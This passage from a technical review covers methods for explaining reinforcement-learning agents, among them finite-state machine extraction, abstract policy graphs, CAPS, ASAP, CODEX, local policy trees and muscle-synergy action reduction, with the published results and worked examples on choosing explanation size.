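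This helps explain why, surprisingly, narrower layers sometimes produced larger machines in Koul and colleagues' experiments. They tested the method on tasks whose smallest correct machine is known. In the Mode Counter tasks, the agent has to keep choosing the action that matches a hidden mode. In one version, Tracker, it has to combine its observations with a count of the steps. The Tomita grammars are seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. Grammar 5 accepts a string if it has even numbers of both 0s and 1s, and grammar 6 accepts it if the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of three.

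| Task | Width for memory | Width for observations | Memory codes found | States after merging | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 4 | 4 | 58 | 50 | 98% |
| Tracker | 4 | 8 | 23 | 10 | 100% |
| Tracker | 8 | 4 | 91 | 10 | 100% |
| Tracker | 8 | 8 | 85 | 10 | 100% |
| Grammar 5 | 8 | None needed | 192 | 115 | 96% |
| Grammar 5 | 16 | None needed | 316 | 4 | 100% |
| Grammar 6 | 8 | None needed | 100 | 12 | 98% |
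| Grammar 6 | 16 | None needed | 518 | 11 | 99% |

For grammar 5, doubling the layer's width from eight to 16 units raised the number of codes used from 192 to 316 but cut the final machine from 115 states to the correct four. The eight-unit layer had enough possible codes (6,561), but its errors prevented states from being merged. In Tracker, Koul and colleagues found that the policy still performed perfectly with either narrow layer inserted alone and failed only with both, because their errors combined.

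For a short explanation, it is therefore safer to try several widths and choose the smallest minimised machine that keeps full accuracy than to start with the narrowest layer. If narrowing the layer makes the machine grow, the layer is probably too narrow. This effect didn't appear in five of the seven grammars or the two other versions of Mode Counter, where every width gave the correct machine.

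Grammar 6 is harder to judge. Three states are enough to track the remainder after dividing by three, but the method found 11 or 12. The recurrent network was only 99% accurate, so some of the extra states may describe its mistakes. If so, a three-state machine would fit the grammar better but describe the network less accurately. Separating the network's errors from the code's would require comparing their answers string by string.

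### Six Atari games

Koul and colleagues then applied the method to six Atari games, using two widths for the memory (64 and 128) and two for the observations (100 and 400). The table gives the range over the four combinations.

| Game | Original score | Score with codes | Memory codes found | States after merging | Observation symbols after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
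| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The smallest Pong machine achieves the maximum score with three memory states, one for each action, and 10 observation symbols. In Freeway, the agent always moves up. In Bowling, it ignores the screen, performing an opening sequence of actions and then repeating a loop. Koul and colleagues hadn't noticed this by watching it play.

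The bottleneck in these experiments had two or four times as many units as the network's memory, which held 32 numbers. It compressed the memory by limiting each unit to three values. Sixty-four such units can hold about 101 bits, while 32 numbers stored at 32 bits each take up 1,024. The agent also used very few of the roughly $3 \times 10^{30}$ codes that 64 units allow. Layer width is therefore a poor measure of the explanation's size, and papers should report the number of codes in use and the number of states after merging.

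In Breakout, replacing states with codes lowered the agent's score from 773 to between 377 and 423. The agent has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the policy with codes didn't press it, and the game timed out. Koul and colleagues traced this to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game. An autoencoder minimises its average error over the recording, so a situation that occurs once per board hardly affects its training, just as the low battery hardly affects the cart's agreement score.

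They had already tried to make the recording more varied by running the agent normally for a random number of steps and then making it take random actions 30% of the time. This produces more unusual states in general, but it doesn't target the moment after the first board. One could record extra examples of that moment or give it more weight in training, but only if someone already knows that it matters.

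A wider memory layer didn't help with Breakout. Layers of width 128 scored 377 and 379, while layers of width 64 scored 415 and 423. In Space Invaders, the widest pair of layers scored best, at 1,430, but another pair with the same memory width scored worst, at 1,040. Each combination has only one result, so these differences may be due to chance.

In all six games, the score was the same before and after merging, so the quantized layers caused the whole drop in Breakout. Anyone using the method should measure performance both before and after merging, because improving the code won't fix a bad merge. Koul and colleagues report only scores for the Atari games, so it is unclear how often the machines choose the same action as the original agents.

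### Minimised machines can hide meaning

The three-state Pong machine is small but difficult to understand. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) looked at the screens that led into one state of a minimised Pong machine and found that they showed quite different situations. Minimisation preserves the machine's actions without regard to what its states mean to a person.

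They therefore started from the full machine and simplified only the drawing. A series of states that always runs in the same order becomes one arrow labelled with the length of the series. Parallel arrows between two states become one, and a loop that the agent repeats a fixed number of times becomes a straight sequence. The remaining states are the decision points, where the observation affects what happens next. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only five decision points, so it was much simpler than its number of states suggested.

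For each decision point, they compared pairs of observations that led to different branches and calculated which parts of the screen accounted for the difference. Pong had one decision point, which led to three possible loops. The observations there differed only slightly in the ball's position, because the ball starts each round in a slightly different place depending on whether the round is odd or even.

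Danesh and colleagues then tested whether such choices mattered by removing branches one at a time, starting with the least used. Each time, they sent the agent down the most common branch instead and kept the change if performance stayed within a set tolerance. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | States in full machine | Decision points in full machine | Decision points after pruning | States in minimised machine | Return: full / pruned / minimised |
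|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 60 / 60 / 60 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 1,820 / 1,820 / 1,820 |
| Cart-pole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 500 / 500 / 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | −80.7 after pruning; −77.1 full; −80.0 minimised |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 | 204.9 / 197.3 / 147.0 |

In all seven Atari games tested, pruning removed every decision point. The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions could earn the same score without using the screen as input. The control tasks start differently each time, so the observations mattered. The pruned cart-pole machine, for example, moves left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold and then moves right.

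Pruning can show what matters for return, but it can also make the explanation less faithful, because the Pong agent behaves differently in odd and even rounds.

Repeating the same game also limits what the minimised machines can show. Koul and colleagues concluded that their Pong agent needs no memory, because each observation symbol always leads to the same action. Danesh and colleagues found a Pong machine with no decision points even before pruning, which suggests that such an agent needs no observations. These conclusions are compatible because, when every game is the same, almost every step has its own memory code and its own observation code, so either code is enough to identify the step. Neither result shows how the agent would respond if the game varied.

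A related problem is that many pairs of memory and observation codes never occur during play. One of the Pong machines had 373 memory codes and 372 observation codes, which makes 138,756 possible pairs, but a repetitive game produces very few of them. The minimisation method, which Paull and Unger published in 1959, allows blanks in the transition table and can fill them in whatever way lets more states merge. The agent never reaches these filled-in entries in a deterministic game, but it may reach them often in Lunar Lander. That would explain why the minimised machine earned 147.0 there when the full one earned 204.9. If the two machines were equivalent, their returns should differ only by chance.

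The approach worked poorly on versions of the Atari games with added randomness. Different episodes produced mostly different codes, so the machine kept growing as the recording got longer. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either their method is inadequate or the networks store many separate action sequences and follow whichever is closest. If the second explanation is right, no small machine would describe these agents accurately.

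### Abstract policy graphs

The other route is to record any agent, with or without a recurrent network, then group its states and count how often each group leads to each of the others. Saulières's survey lists nine works that fit a graph to an existing policy, including both of the studies above, compared with 17 that fit a decision tree.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, call the result an abstract policy graph. Their method first separates the recorded states by the agent's action. It then repeatedly picks the group and feature with the highest importance score and splits that group in two. For a yes-or-no feature $f$, the importance is the size of

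$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values $V^\pi(s)$ of the group's states with the feature off and on, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of those states. Splitting stops when no feature in any group has an importance above a threshold $\varepsilon$. The researcher therefore sets $\varepsilon$, and the data then determine the number of groups.

Separating the states by action first gives even rare actions their own groups. The cart, for example, would have a group for charging at any threshold. The later splits are more likely to miss rare features because of the square root in the formula. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a feature can change the average value by up to 2 without causing a split if it is on half the time, and by up to 5.1 if it is on 4% of the time.

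Topin and Veloso set $\varepsilon$ to the smallest gap in value between the best and second-best actions, which was 1 in their tests. They reason that if a feature's importance is below $\varepsilon$, changing the feature should not change the value by more than $\varepsilon$. The square root is never above one half, so the actual limit is at least $2\varepsilon$.

They tested the method on a simulated factory in which the agent makes a product from parts, some of which require other parts. Each yes-or-no feature records whether the agent has a particular item, so 15 items give 32,768 states. The method correctly classified features as important or unimportant in over 93% of cases with data from 10% of the states, and in 98.7% with data from 80%.

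Topin and Veloso also varied the number of states from 32 to about 1.07 billion. The number of states doubled with each added item, while the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. This is encouraging, but the test favoured the method because they generated only tasks that took about $2m$ steps to finish, which kept the agent's plans short even when the state space was large. They suggest that the number of groups depends more on the length of the plan than on the number of states. An agent with long and varied plans could therefore need a far larger graph.

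The graph's arrows are also approximate, because they are drawn as if the next group depended only on the current one, although states within a group may lead to different places. The graph predicted later actions correctly in deterministic factories, but in random ones its accuracy fell steadily as the predictions extended further ahead. A graph can therefore give the right action for every group and still describe the agent's route badly, so its predictions need testing over several steps.

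### CAPS and the height of the tree

An abstract policy graph gives each group a number, so the reader has to work out what the group means. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) added descriptions in words. The user supplies simple statements about the task, such as "moving right slowly". The method records fewer than 500 steps and clusters them using the state, the action and the agent's value estimate. It then describes each cluster with the statements that are true of enough of its states.

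The clustering method scatters artificial points evenly through the space and trains a decision tree to separate them from the real ones. Regions dense with real points become the clusters. Cutting the tree at a lower height merges neighbouring clusters, so a user can switch between a coarse graph and a detailed one without starting again.

The user can choose the height or leave it to a formula. For the set of clusters $C$ at each height, the formula adds three costs and picks the height with the lowest total:

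$$\zeta(C) + \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} H(c) + \alpha\,|C|$$

The first term, $\zeta$, is the mean squared difference between each cluster's average value and the value predicted from the clusters that follow it. $H(c)$ is the entropy of the actions in cluster $c$, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action there. The last term penalises large graphs, with a weight $\alpha$ that the user still has to choose.

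The result also depends on the scale of the rewards, because $\zeta$ is in squared units of value and the other terms are not. Suppose one height gives six clusters, with a $\zeta$ of 4.0 and a mean entropy of 0.5, and the next height gives 11 clusters, with a $\zeta$ of 1.5 and a mean entropy of 0.3.

| Setting | Total for 6 clusters | Total for 11 clusters | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 5.10 | 2.90 | 11 clusters |
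| $\alpha = 1$ | 10.50 | 12.80 | 6 clusters |
| $\alpha = 0.1$, all rewards divided by 10 | 1.14 | 1.42 | 6 clusters |

Dividing every reward by 10 changes the chosen explanation, even though it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The formula for $\zeta$ also leaves out the reward received on the current step, so in a task with a reward of −1 per step, even a perfect clustering would have a $\zeta$ of 1. Rescaling the values before applying the formula would fix the first problem, but $\alpha$ would still have to be chosen. The elbow rule and rate–distortion theory use the error at each size to address the same trade-off.

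McCalmon and colleagues compared CAPS with Topin and Veloso's graphs and with an earlier clustering method by Zahavy and colleagues. CAPS had similar or better action agreement in four of five tasks. The exception was a small grid, where Topin and Veloso's method could practically memorise the policy.

They also showed 120 online workers a picture of the car in the valley, with one of the three graphs or no graph. Workers with a graph had to identify the matching group and the agent's next action. In the paper's headline result, 80% of people using CAPS got both right, against 10% for the next best method, but this includes only the 20 people in each condition who took longest. Among all respondents, the figures were 70% for CAPS, 16% for Zahavy and colleagues' graph and 3% for Topin and Veloso's.

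The difference is still large, but it isn't evidence that CAPS chose a better number of groups, because only the CAPS graph had descriptions in words, and most people with Topin and Veloso's graph failed at the first step, finding the right group. McCalmon and colleagues also compared CAPS graphs of different sizes, and the size chosen by the formula gave the best combination of comprehension and low entropy. That comparison is more relevant, though it covers only one task with two state features.

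*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extends this method by adding information to the groups, but sets the graph's size in the same way. In groups where the agent is unusually certain of its action, the user can ask what would happen if it did something else, and the method reports the likely number of remaining steps and the chance of failure. The user can therefore get answers to more questions from a small graph without adding groups.

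### Grouping by which features matter

Describing groups in words requires someone to write the statements. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, avoided this by grouping states according to which features affect the agent's decision. For each group, the method learns an attention map $g$, a list of weights between 0 and 1, one per feature. It then builds a masked state

$$\hat s = g \odot s + (1 - g) \odot s_{\text{base}}$$

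in which $\odot$ multiplies the lists number by number and $s_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline, usually the start of an episode. A weight of 1 keeps the feature's real value and a weight of 0 replaces it with the baseline value. Training looks for groups and weights that leave the agent's action probabilities almost unchanged, while keeping the weights small and placing each state firmly in one group.

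A low weight does not always mean that the agent ignores a feature. In the valley task, one group has zero weight on both position and speed because the agent acts there as it would at the start of the episode, which is the baseline. A different baseline would give different weights.

Bekkemoen and Langseth set the number of groups by hand. They ran the method several times, inspected the groups and chose the smallest number that seemed to keep similar states together. They say choosing this number is difficult and leave an automatic method to future work.

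The ASAP paper tested its groups of states by assigning each group a single action and having the agent take the action assigned to its current state's group. It compared ASAP with standard clustering of the raw states and of the activations in the policy network's last hidden layer.

| Task | Groups | Original agent | ASAP | Clusters of raw states | Clusters of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
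| Car in a valley | 5 | −114.4 | −133.1 | −200.0 | −114.4 |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 43.9 | 201.5 |
| Acrobot | 10 | −73.1 | −96.5 | −500.0 | −88.6 |
| Flappy Bird | 11 | 479.8 | 457.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 305.9 | 337.7 | 51.5 | 309.9 |

With five groups in cart-pole, the return is 500.0 or 43.9 depending on what the groups are based on. Adding more groups would be a poor fix for the lower return, since a better basis needs only five. Clustering raw states has the same weakness as PCA, because it groups states with similar readings even when a small difference changes the action. Clusters of activations reflect the policy more directly and beat ASAP in two tasks, but they fail completely in Flappy Bird, where one badly timed flap can end the game.

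These returns don't show that the groups' actions match the agent's, and in Swimmer ten fixed actions earned more than the agent did. The Flappy Bird agent occasionally flaps in a group of states where it usually does nothing, and giving each group one action removes those flaps. Measuring agreement separately for each action would show how many flaps the explanation misses.

### Rare events and the minimum cluster size

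Some clustering methods have no setting for the number of clusters. *CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) sets a minimum cluster size instead and treats anything that doesn't fit into a cluster of at least that size as noise. It describes episodes in short sentences, such as "The door is open", and uses a language model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers. It then clusters the lists and picks typical sentences from each cluster as a summary.

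The minimum cluster size determines whether rare events appear in the summary. One episode of the strategy game StarCraft II produced 530 sentences. With a minimum of 20, the method found 12 clusters and wrote a 15-line summary. It discarded as noise the sentences about units forming and leaving groups. With a minimum of 10, these sentences formed their own cluster and appeared in a longer summary. In 250 steps, the cart would charge about ten times, so a minimum of 20 would almost certainly produce no charging cluster.

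Mathes and colleagues suggest letting users adjust the setting as they read. This is sensible, but a reader who sees only the coarse summary can't tell that anything is missing. Printing the discarded sentences, or at least their number and a few examples, would help.

They also tried five minimum sizes on 100 episodes of a simple maze game, with five settings for the step that prepares the data for clustering. The table gives the results for one language model at two of those settings. The separation score (silhouette coefficient) approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart.

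| Minimum cluster size | Sentences clustered, 10 neighbours | Separation, 10 neighbours | Sentences clustered, 30 neighbours | Separation, 30 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.1% | 0.719 | 87.5% | 0.620 |
| 10 | 98.6% | 0.902 | 98.5% | 0.825 |
| 15 | 93.8% | 0.863 | 97.6% | 0.860 |
| 20 | 89.4% | 0.793 | 95.8% | 0.851 |
| 25 | 84.6% | 0.696 | 94.4% | 0.833 |

With 10 neighbours, a minimum of 10 gives the best separation, but with 30 neighbours, a minimum of 15 does, so even by this criterion the best minimum depends on the number of neighbours. More importantly, separation measures how distinct the sentences are and isn't directly connected to the agent's decisions. Well-separated clusters could still leave out the event that explains why the agent failed.

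Clustering the agent's internal states directly gave mixed results. In one maze episode, 24 internal states formed three clusters, with boundaries near the moments when the agent picked up a key and opened a door. In StarCraft II, the method marked every state as noise. Mathes and colleagues suggest that the game's complexity and shorter training may explain this. Danesh and colleagues had the same difficulty in random Atari games, where the states didn't fall into a small number of recurring groups.

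### Larger clusters and training for explanation

*ATA* (2025) reports that abstract policy graphs with larger clusters had higher fidelity, which appears to contradict the assumption behind the CAPS formula that more clusters give a more faithful explanation. It uses this finding to train agents that are easier to explain. Training on abstracted states widens the clusters, and a second clustering step then ensures that all the states in a cluster have the same action. Cluster size therefore depends partly on how the agent learned. The method gave up to 26.63% higher fidelity than earlier methods while keeping rewards competitive, and users predicted the agent's actions 35.7% more accurately on average.

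The pattern doesn't mean that merging groups makes an existing agent's explanation more faithful. On the recorded states, merging two groups can lower the best possible agreement but can't raise it. On new states, larger groups may do better because each group's action is based on more examples. Large clusters may also indicate a simple policy that takes the same action over wide regions and would be easy to summarise by any method.

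ATA's training makes such policies more likely, which is useful for someone who has not yet trained an agent. Someone explaining an agent already in use has to choose the number of groups by testing several values on episodes not used to form the groups, and report the recall of each action at each value.

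## Reducing the action space

Merging two actions changes how an explanation describes what the agent does, whereas leaving out a state feature makes it vaguer about when the agent acts. Suppose an explanation of the cart treats charging and driving as a single action, "does not brake". Action agreement then rises from 96.2% to 100%, because the obstacle and speed readings are enough to predict whether the agent brakes, but the explanation no longer mentions charging. The majority-action baseline also rises, from 91.2% to 95%.

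Merging actions cannot lower agreement on the merged labels, because actions that matched before still match. A fair comparison of explanations requires converting each merged action back into one of the original actions. If "does not brake" is converted to driving, agreement is 96.2% again.

### When two actions can be merged

Merging actions $a$ and $b$ loses nothing about their effects if, in every visited state $s$, they earn the same reward and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities:

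$$r(s,a) = r(s,b), \qquad p(s' \mid s,a) = p(s' \mid s,b)$$

A weaker test requires only that $Q^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,b)$. This is enough for building a controller, but the test could merge passing an obstacle on the left with passing it on the right.

Two actions can pass either test in almost every state and fail it in a few important ones. In Breakout, "fire" usually has the same effect as "do nothing", but merging it into "do nothing" would remove the action that continues the game after the first board.

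One command can also serve several purposes. Firing the main engine slows the spacecraft's descent when it is upright and pushes it sideways when it is tilted. *Arnold* (An, Chiappa and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with simulated muscles, whose role changes with the task. An explanation may therefore need to split an action by purpose as well as merge actions that do the same thing.

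The available methods depend on whether the actions are discrete or continuous. Discrete actions are labels that can't be meaningfully averaged, as ReShap's linear regression showed, so one can only keep, drop or merge them. Continuous controls can be blended, so a few patterns can replace many controls. Reducing either type seems much less common in explanations than reducing states. Most work on continuous controls uses the reduced actions to train new agents or to study how bodies move.

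### Local policy trees

*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) shortens a list of discrete actions by showing only those the agent is likely to take soon. It arranges them in a tree, where each path from the root is a sequence of actions that may follow from the current state. Each node is an action, rather than a test of state features as in a decision tree, and is shown with the estimated probability of reaching it, its estimated value and examples of states that lead to it.

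The method needs a simulator of the task and a policy that gives action values or probabilities. It builds the tree as follows:

1. Make many copies of the current state and apply the agent's chosen action to all of them. This action is the root.
2. Simulate one step for each copy and set aside those whose episode has ended.
3. Find the action the agent would take in each new state, and rank the actions by frequency.
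4. Create a node for each of the $k$ commonest actions, starting with $k=1$. Assign each remaining copy to the node whose action is closest to the agent's own choice.
5. Add up the deviations that these reassignments cause. If the total is above a threshold $\delta^*$ and the number of nodes is below a limit, increase $k$ by one and return to step 4.
6. Repeat from step 2 within each node that has enough copies, until the episodes end or the tree reaches a depth limit.

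For a policy based on action values, the total deviation is

$$\delta = \sum_s \left[\max_{a'} \hat Q(s,a') - \hat Q(s,a_{\text{node}})\right]$$

where $\hat Q$ is the agent's own estimate and $a_{\text{node}}$ is the action of the node that holds state $s$. Each term is a value error. For a policy that gives probabilities, Mern and colleagues suggest using the difference in action probability instead.

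### The stopping rule on the cart

Suppose 1,000 simulated copies of the cart take its three actions in their usual proportions at the next step. The table gives invented losses for replacing the right action with another.

| Right action | Copies | Loss if it drives | Loss if it brakes | Loss if it charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 912 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Brake | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Charge | 38 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

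With $k=1$, the only node is driving, and $\delta = 50 \times 10 + 38 \times 0.5 = 519$. With $k=2$, braking gets its own node. The 38 copies that should charge join the driving node, because driving adds less to $\delta$ than braking would, and $\delta$ falls to 19. With $k=3$, $\delta$ is zero.

A threshold of 20 gives two nodes and an explanation that leaves out charging, because missing a single charge causes only a small value error.

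The result also depends on the number of copies, because the published algorithm sums the deviations instead of averaging them. With 2,000 copies in the same proportions, $\delta$ at $k=2$ would be 38, so the same threshold of 20 would give three nodes and include charging. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of copies fixes this, giving 0.019 in both cases.

The node limit can also exclude actions whose omission causes a large loss, since the method adds actions in order of frequency. If the loss were 10 for a missed charge and 0.5 for a missed brake, the method would still give braking a node before charging. With a limit of two nodes, it would leave charging out, even though $\delta$ could still be as high as 380, depending on the loss from braking instead of charging. Adding whichever action reduces $\delta$ most would avoid this.

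Reassigned copies also affect the later levels. The simulation moves each copy forward with its node's action, so the 38 copies that should have charged continue as if the cart had driven. The later levels therefore partly describe a cart that never charges.

The minimum number of copies per node also limits the size of the tree. With 1,000 copies and a minimum of 250, at most four nodes at any level can continue. In the cart example, only the driving node could continue. The braking node would have nothing after it, so a reader could not see what the cart does once it has stopped.

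### Results for tree size and fidelity

Mern and colleagues first tested the trees in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal and avoid traps. Its moves sometimes go wrong, and each step carries a penalty of 1. They changed one setting at a time from a default and built 2,500 trees for each configuration. They followed each tree to a leaf (a node with nothing after it), then let the original policy finish the episode. The last column below shows the loss in performance divided by the average leaf depth.

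| Setting | Change in performance | Average leaf depth | Loss per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: threshold 0.01, depth limit 10, 4 actions, moves succeed 90% of the time | −4.4% | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Threshold 0.005 | −5.7% | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Threshold 0.1 | −3.1% | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Depth limit 3 | −1.3% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Depth limit 5 | −2.9% | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 8 actions | −2.6% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 16 actions | −1.0% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
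| Moves succeed 70% of the time | −8.0% | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Moves always succeed | 0.0% | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The tree loses less with a deviation threshold of 0.1 than with one of 0.01, but the looser threshold also makes the tree shallower, so control returns to the original policy sooner. The loss per level is about the same for both, so these scores don't show which threshold to choose. Mern and colleagues also attribute the better scores with more actions to shallower trees, and add that a wrong move may do less harm when many moves go in roughly the right direction.

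The original policy also helps before the tree reaches a leaf, by picking the best action the tree allows at each step. The scores measure how much worse the policy does when restricted to the tree, but not how well a person could predict the agent from it. A more direct test would run the unrestricted agent from the same state and count how often it takes an action missing from the tree. For the cart with no charging node, this would happen in 3.8% of steps. If steps were independent, about 32% of ten-step runs would leave the tree at least once.

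In the second task, an agent with eight actions chose the order in which to start vaccination programmes in several cities. The original network scored an average of −149.8. The trees, built with 2,000 copies for each of 100 starting states, scored −152.2, a loss of 1.6%. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the policy near the current state, scored −184.2, a loss of 23.0%. The gap is large, but the comparison favours the trees because the network was choosing among the trees' actions.

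The average state at each node of the vaccine tree showed that the agent initially favoured cities where more people were still susceptible over the most heavily infected ones. This gave the vaccine time to protect those people. The averages are useful here because the states are proportions of a population, but they may be meaningless for states made of categories.

The third task was to defend a computer network with four local networks of ten workstations each. The tree showed the agent repeatedly scanning one local network and cleaning a workstation only after finding malware. The tree is readable, but Mern and colleagues don't report a fidelity score for it, so it is unclear how closely it matches the agent.

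### Principal components and muscle synergies

For continuous controls, one can apply PCA to a recording of the agent's actions. Let $\bar a$ be the average action and let the columns of $W_k$ be the first $k$ components. The compressed action is

$$\hat a = \bar a + W_k W_k^\top (a - \bar a)$$

Each component is a pattern across all the controls, and each of the $k$ numbers sets the strength of one pattern. Muscle synergies are such patterns, and researchers often extract them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative values. This suits muscles, which can pull but not push, and a pattern that only activates muscles may be easier to name than one that activates some and relaxes others.

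Bodies have a lot of redundancy that these methods can use. The simulated hand in many of these studies has 39 muscles but only 23 joints, so different commands can produce the same movement.

This redundancy also makes it risky to choose the number of components by explained variance. Suppose two opposing muscles move an elbow, and the torque depends on the difference between their activations. Each activation has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the agent usually tenses or relaxes them together. The first component is their sum, which explains 95% of the variance, and the second is their difference, which explains 5%. Keeping only the first component fixes the difference, so the torque on the elbow stays the same whatever the policy outputs.

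Whether explained variance predicts fidelity therefore depends on how one measures fidelity. It perfectly predicts the mean squared error of $\hat a$ on the recorded actions, because that error equals the variance of the discarded components. Explained variance is then exactly the fraction by which the compressed action reduces the error relative to always using the average action.

It need not predict performance. If the agent's action is close to the best one, a small error costs approximately

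$$V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,\hat a) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i e_i^2$$

where $e_i$ is the error along component $i$ and $h_i$ measures how sharply the value falls in that direction. (The formula assumes that the directions don't interact.) PCA minimises the sum of $e_i^2$ and ignores $h_i$. For the elbow, let $h$ be 1 for the sum and 100 for the difference. Discarding the sum costs $0.5 \times 1 \times 1.9 = 0.95$ on average, while discarding the difference costs $0.5 \times 100 \times 0.1 = 5$. The component with 5% of the variance is the one to keep.

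Recordings from people suggest that this pattern is real. Valero Cuevas (2009) analysed the electrical activity of seven muscles and found consistently less variance in the directions that affected the task than in those that didn't. This fits the idea that the nervous system corrects errors that affect the task and leaves the rest alone. Barradas, Kutch and colleagues (2020), in *When 90% of the variance is not enough*, also found that the muscle activity left over after extracting synergies influences task performance.

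### Restricting a trained policy to fewer components

Researchers can test this directly in a simulated agent by limiting the number of components it acts through. In *Acquiring musculoskeletal skills with curriculum-based reinforcement learning*, Chiappa, Tano and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to rotate two balls in the palm of the 39-muscle hand. The hand's movements followed a small number of patterns, but when they switched off parts of the control signal, they found that more dimensions contributed to performance than a standard synergy analysis suggested.

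An and colleagues extended the test to 11 hand tasks, including reaching with a finger and turning a pen. They extracted components from the muscle commands of a single policy trained on all the tasks. They then ran the policy for 100 episodes per task with its commands restricted to the first component, the first two, and so on up to all 39. Relatively few components were enough for full performance within one task, especially for reaching. However, explained variance systematically underestimated how many components the agent needed. Non-negative matrix factorisation gave consistent results.

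The restriction might also have hurt performance by leading the policy into unfamiliar states. To check, An and colleagues took networks that were each trained on one task, restricted them, and trained them further under the restriction. Reinforcement learning restored performance with fewer components in some of the easier tasks but worsened it in the hardest. Imitation learning mostly made little difference. They conclude that the original test gives a reasonable upper bound on the number of dimensions needed for the task.

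For an explanation, the test without retraining is more relevant. If a retrained policy succeeds with three components, the task can be done with three, but the original agent may still use ten.

*SAR* extracted synergies from agents trained on simple tasks and used them to train new agents on harder ones. Because its purpose was not to explain an agent, it is a poor source for the number of components to keep in an explanation. The table compares *SAR*'s results with those of An and colleagues.

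| Study and body | Components | Variance explained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAR*, legs with 80 muscles | 20 | Over 80% | New policy walked 11.7 m, against 0.8 m without synergies |
| *SAR*, hand with 39 muscles | 20, plus direct control of each muscle | Over 80% | New policy succeeded over 70% of the time at turning 100 objects, against under 20% |
| *SAR*, hand with real-world objects | 8 | About 60% | New policies learned about twice as fast as without synergies |
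| An and colleagues, hand with 39 muscles | 1 to 39 | Measured at each number | Trained policy needed more components than explained variance suggested |
| An and colleagues, 14 of the 80 leg muscles | 4 | 94.7% | Used to compare walking with human data, not to control the agent |

The *SAR* results show that an agent can learn well with components that leave out a fifth of the recorded variance, but not that 20 components would reproduce an existing agent's behaviour. The leg synergies came from an agent that had not learned to walk, so the 80% refers to variance in that agent's commands. In the main hand experiment, the new policy had 59 outputs, 39 for individual muscles and 20 for synergies, so adding synergies made the action space larger.

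Synergies may make a new agent's behaviour more natural. In *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026), a walking controller trained with synergies kept the activity of all eight muscles examined within the range of human variation. "Fidelity" in the title means similarity to people, not how well synergies describe a controller trained without them.

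A better way to choose the number of components for an existing agent is therefore to run it with its commands restricted to the first $k$ components, raising $k$ until its performance and the error in each control are acceptable. Removing components one at a time can also reveal a low-variance component that the agent depends on, so the order by variance is only a starting point.

### One set of patterns or one for each task

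The number of components needed also depends on how much behaviour the explanation covers. An and colleagues needed substantially more components for a set shared by all 11 hand tasks than for a set made for one task. Similarly, *Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics* reports that synergy-based controllers for a robotic hand worked better when the synergies came from movements like those the task required.

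A separate set of patterns for each task may not be simpler for the reader. If each of the 11 tasks needed four patterns of its own, the full explanation could contain 44 patterns, more than the hand's 39 muscles. A report should give both the number of patterns active in one task and the total number the reader has to learn.

An and colleagues also found that the patterns differed much more between tasks than between separately trained versions of their policy. This suggests that an explanation could still apply after retraining. But all the versions learned by imitating the same set of expert policies, which could explain the similarity. Agents trained independently by reinforcement learning would be a stronger test.

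### Explaining consequences instead of commands

Even a short list of motor patterns may not tell a reader much, because a single command often has little effect. In *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, Davoodi and Komeili (2021) make this objection to methods that explain one action at a time, and consider them inadequate for continuous actions. Their method leaves actions out. It groups similar states from a training log, links groups that the agent moved between, and marks those that lead unavoidably to failure in the recorded data. For the current state, it then fits a linear model to the groups reachable within a few steps, to find which state features separate risky groups from safe ones.

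They tested this on a simulated two-legged walker. About 600,000 recorded steps formed about 150,000 groups, 900 of which were risky. In one state, the method identified the angle and speed of the front leg's joint as the main sources of risk. A reader can picture how increasing either would tip the robot over, which would be hard to see from a list of torques.

The disadvantage is that the explanation does not depend on which agent is acting. Two agents in the same state would get the same explanation from the same log, even if one was about to recover its balance and the other was about to fall.

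## Summarising whole episodes with one causal variable

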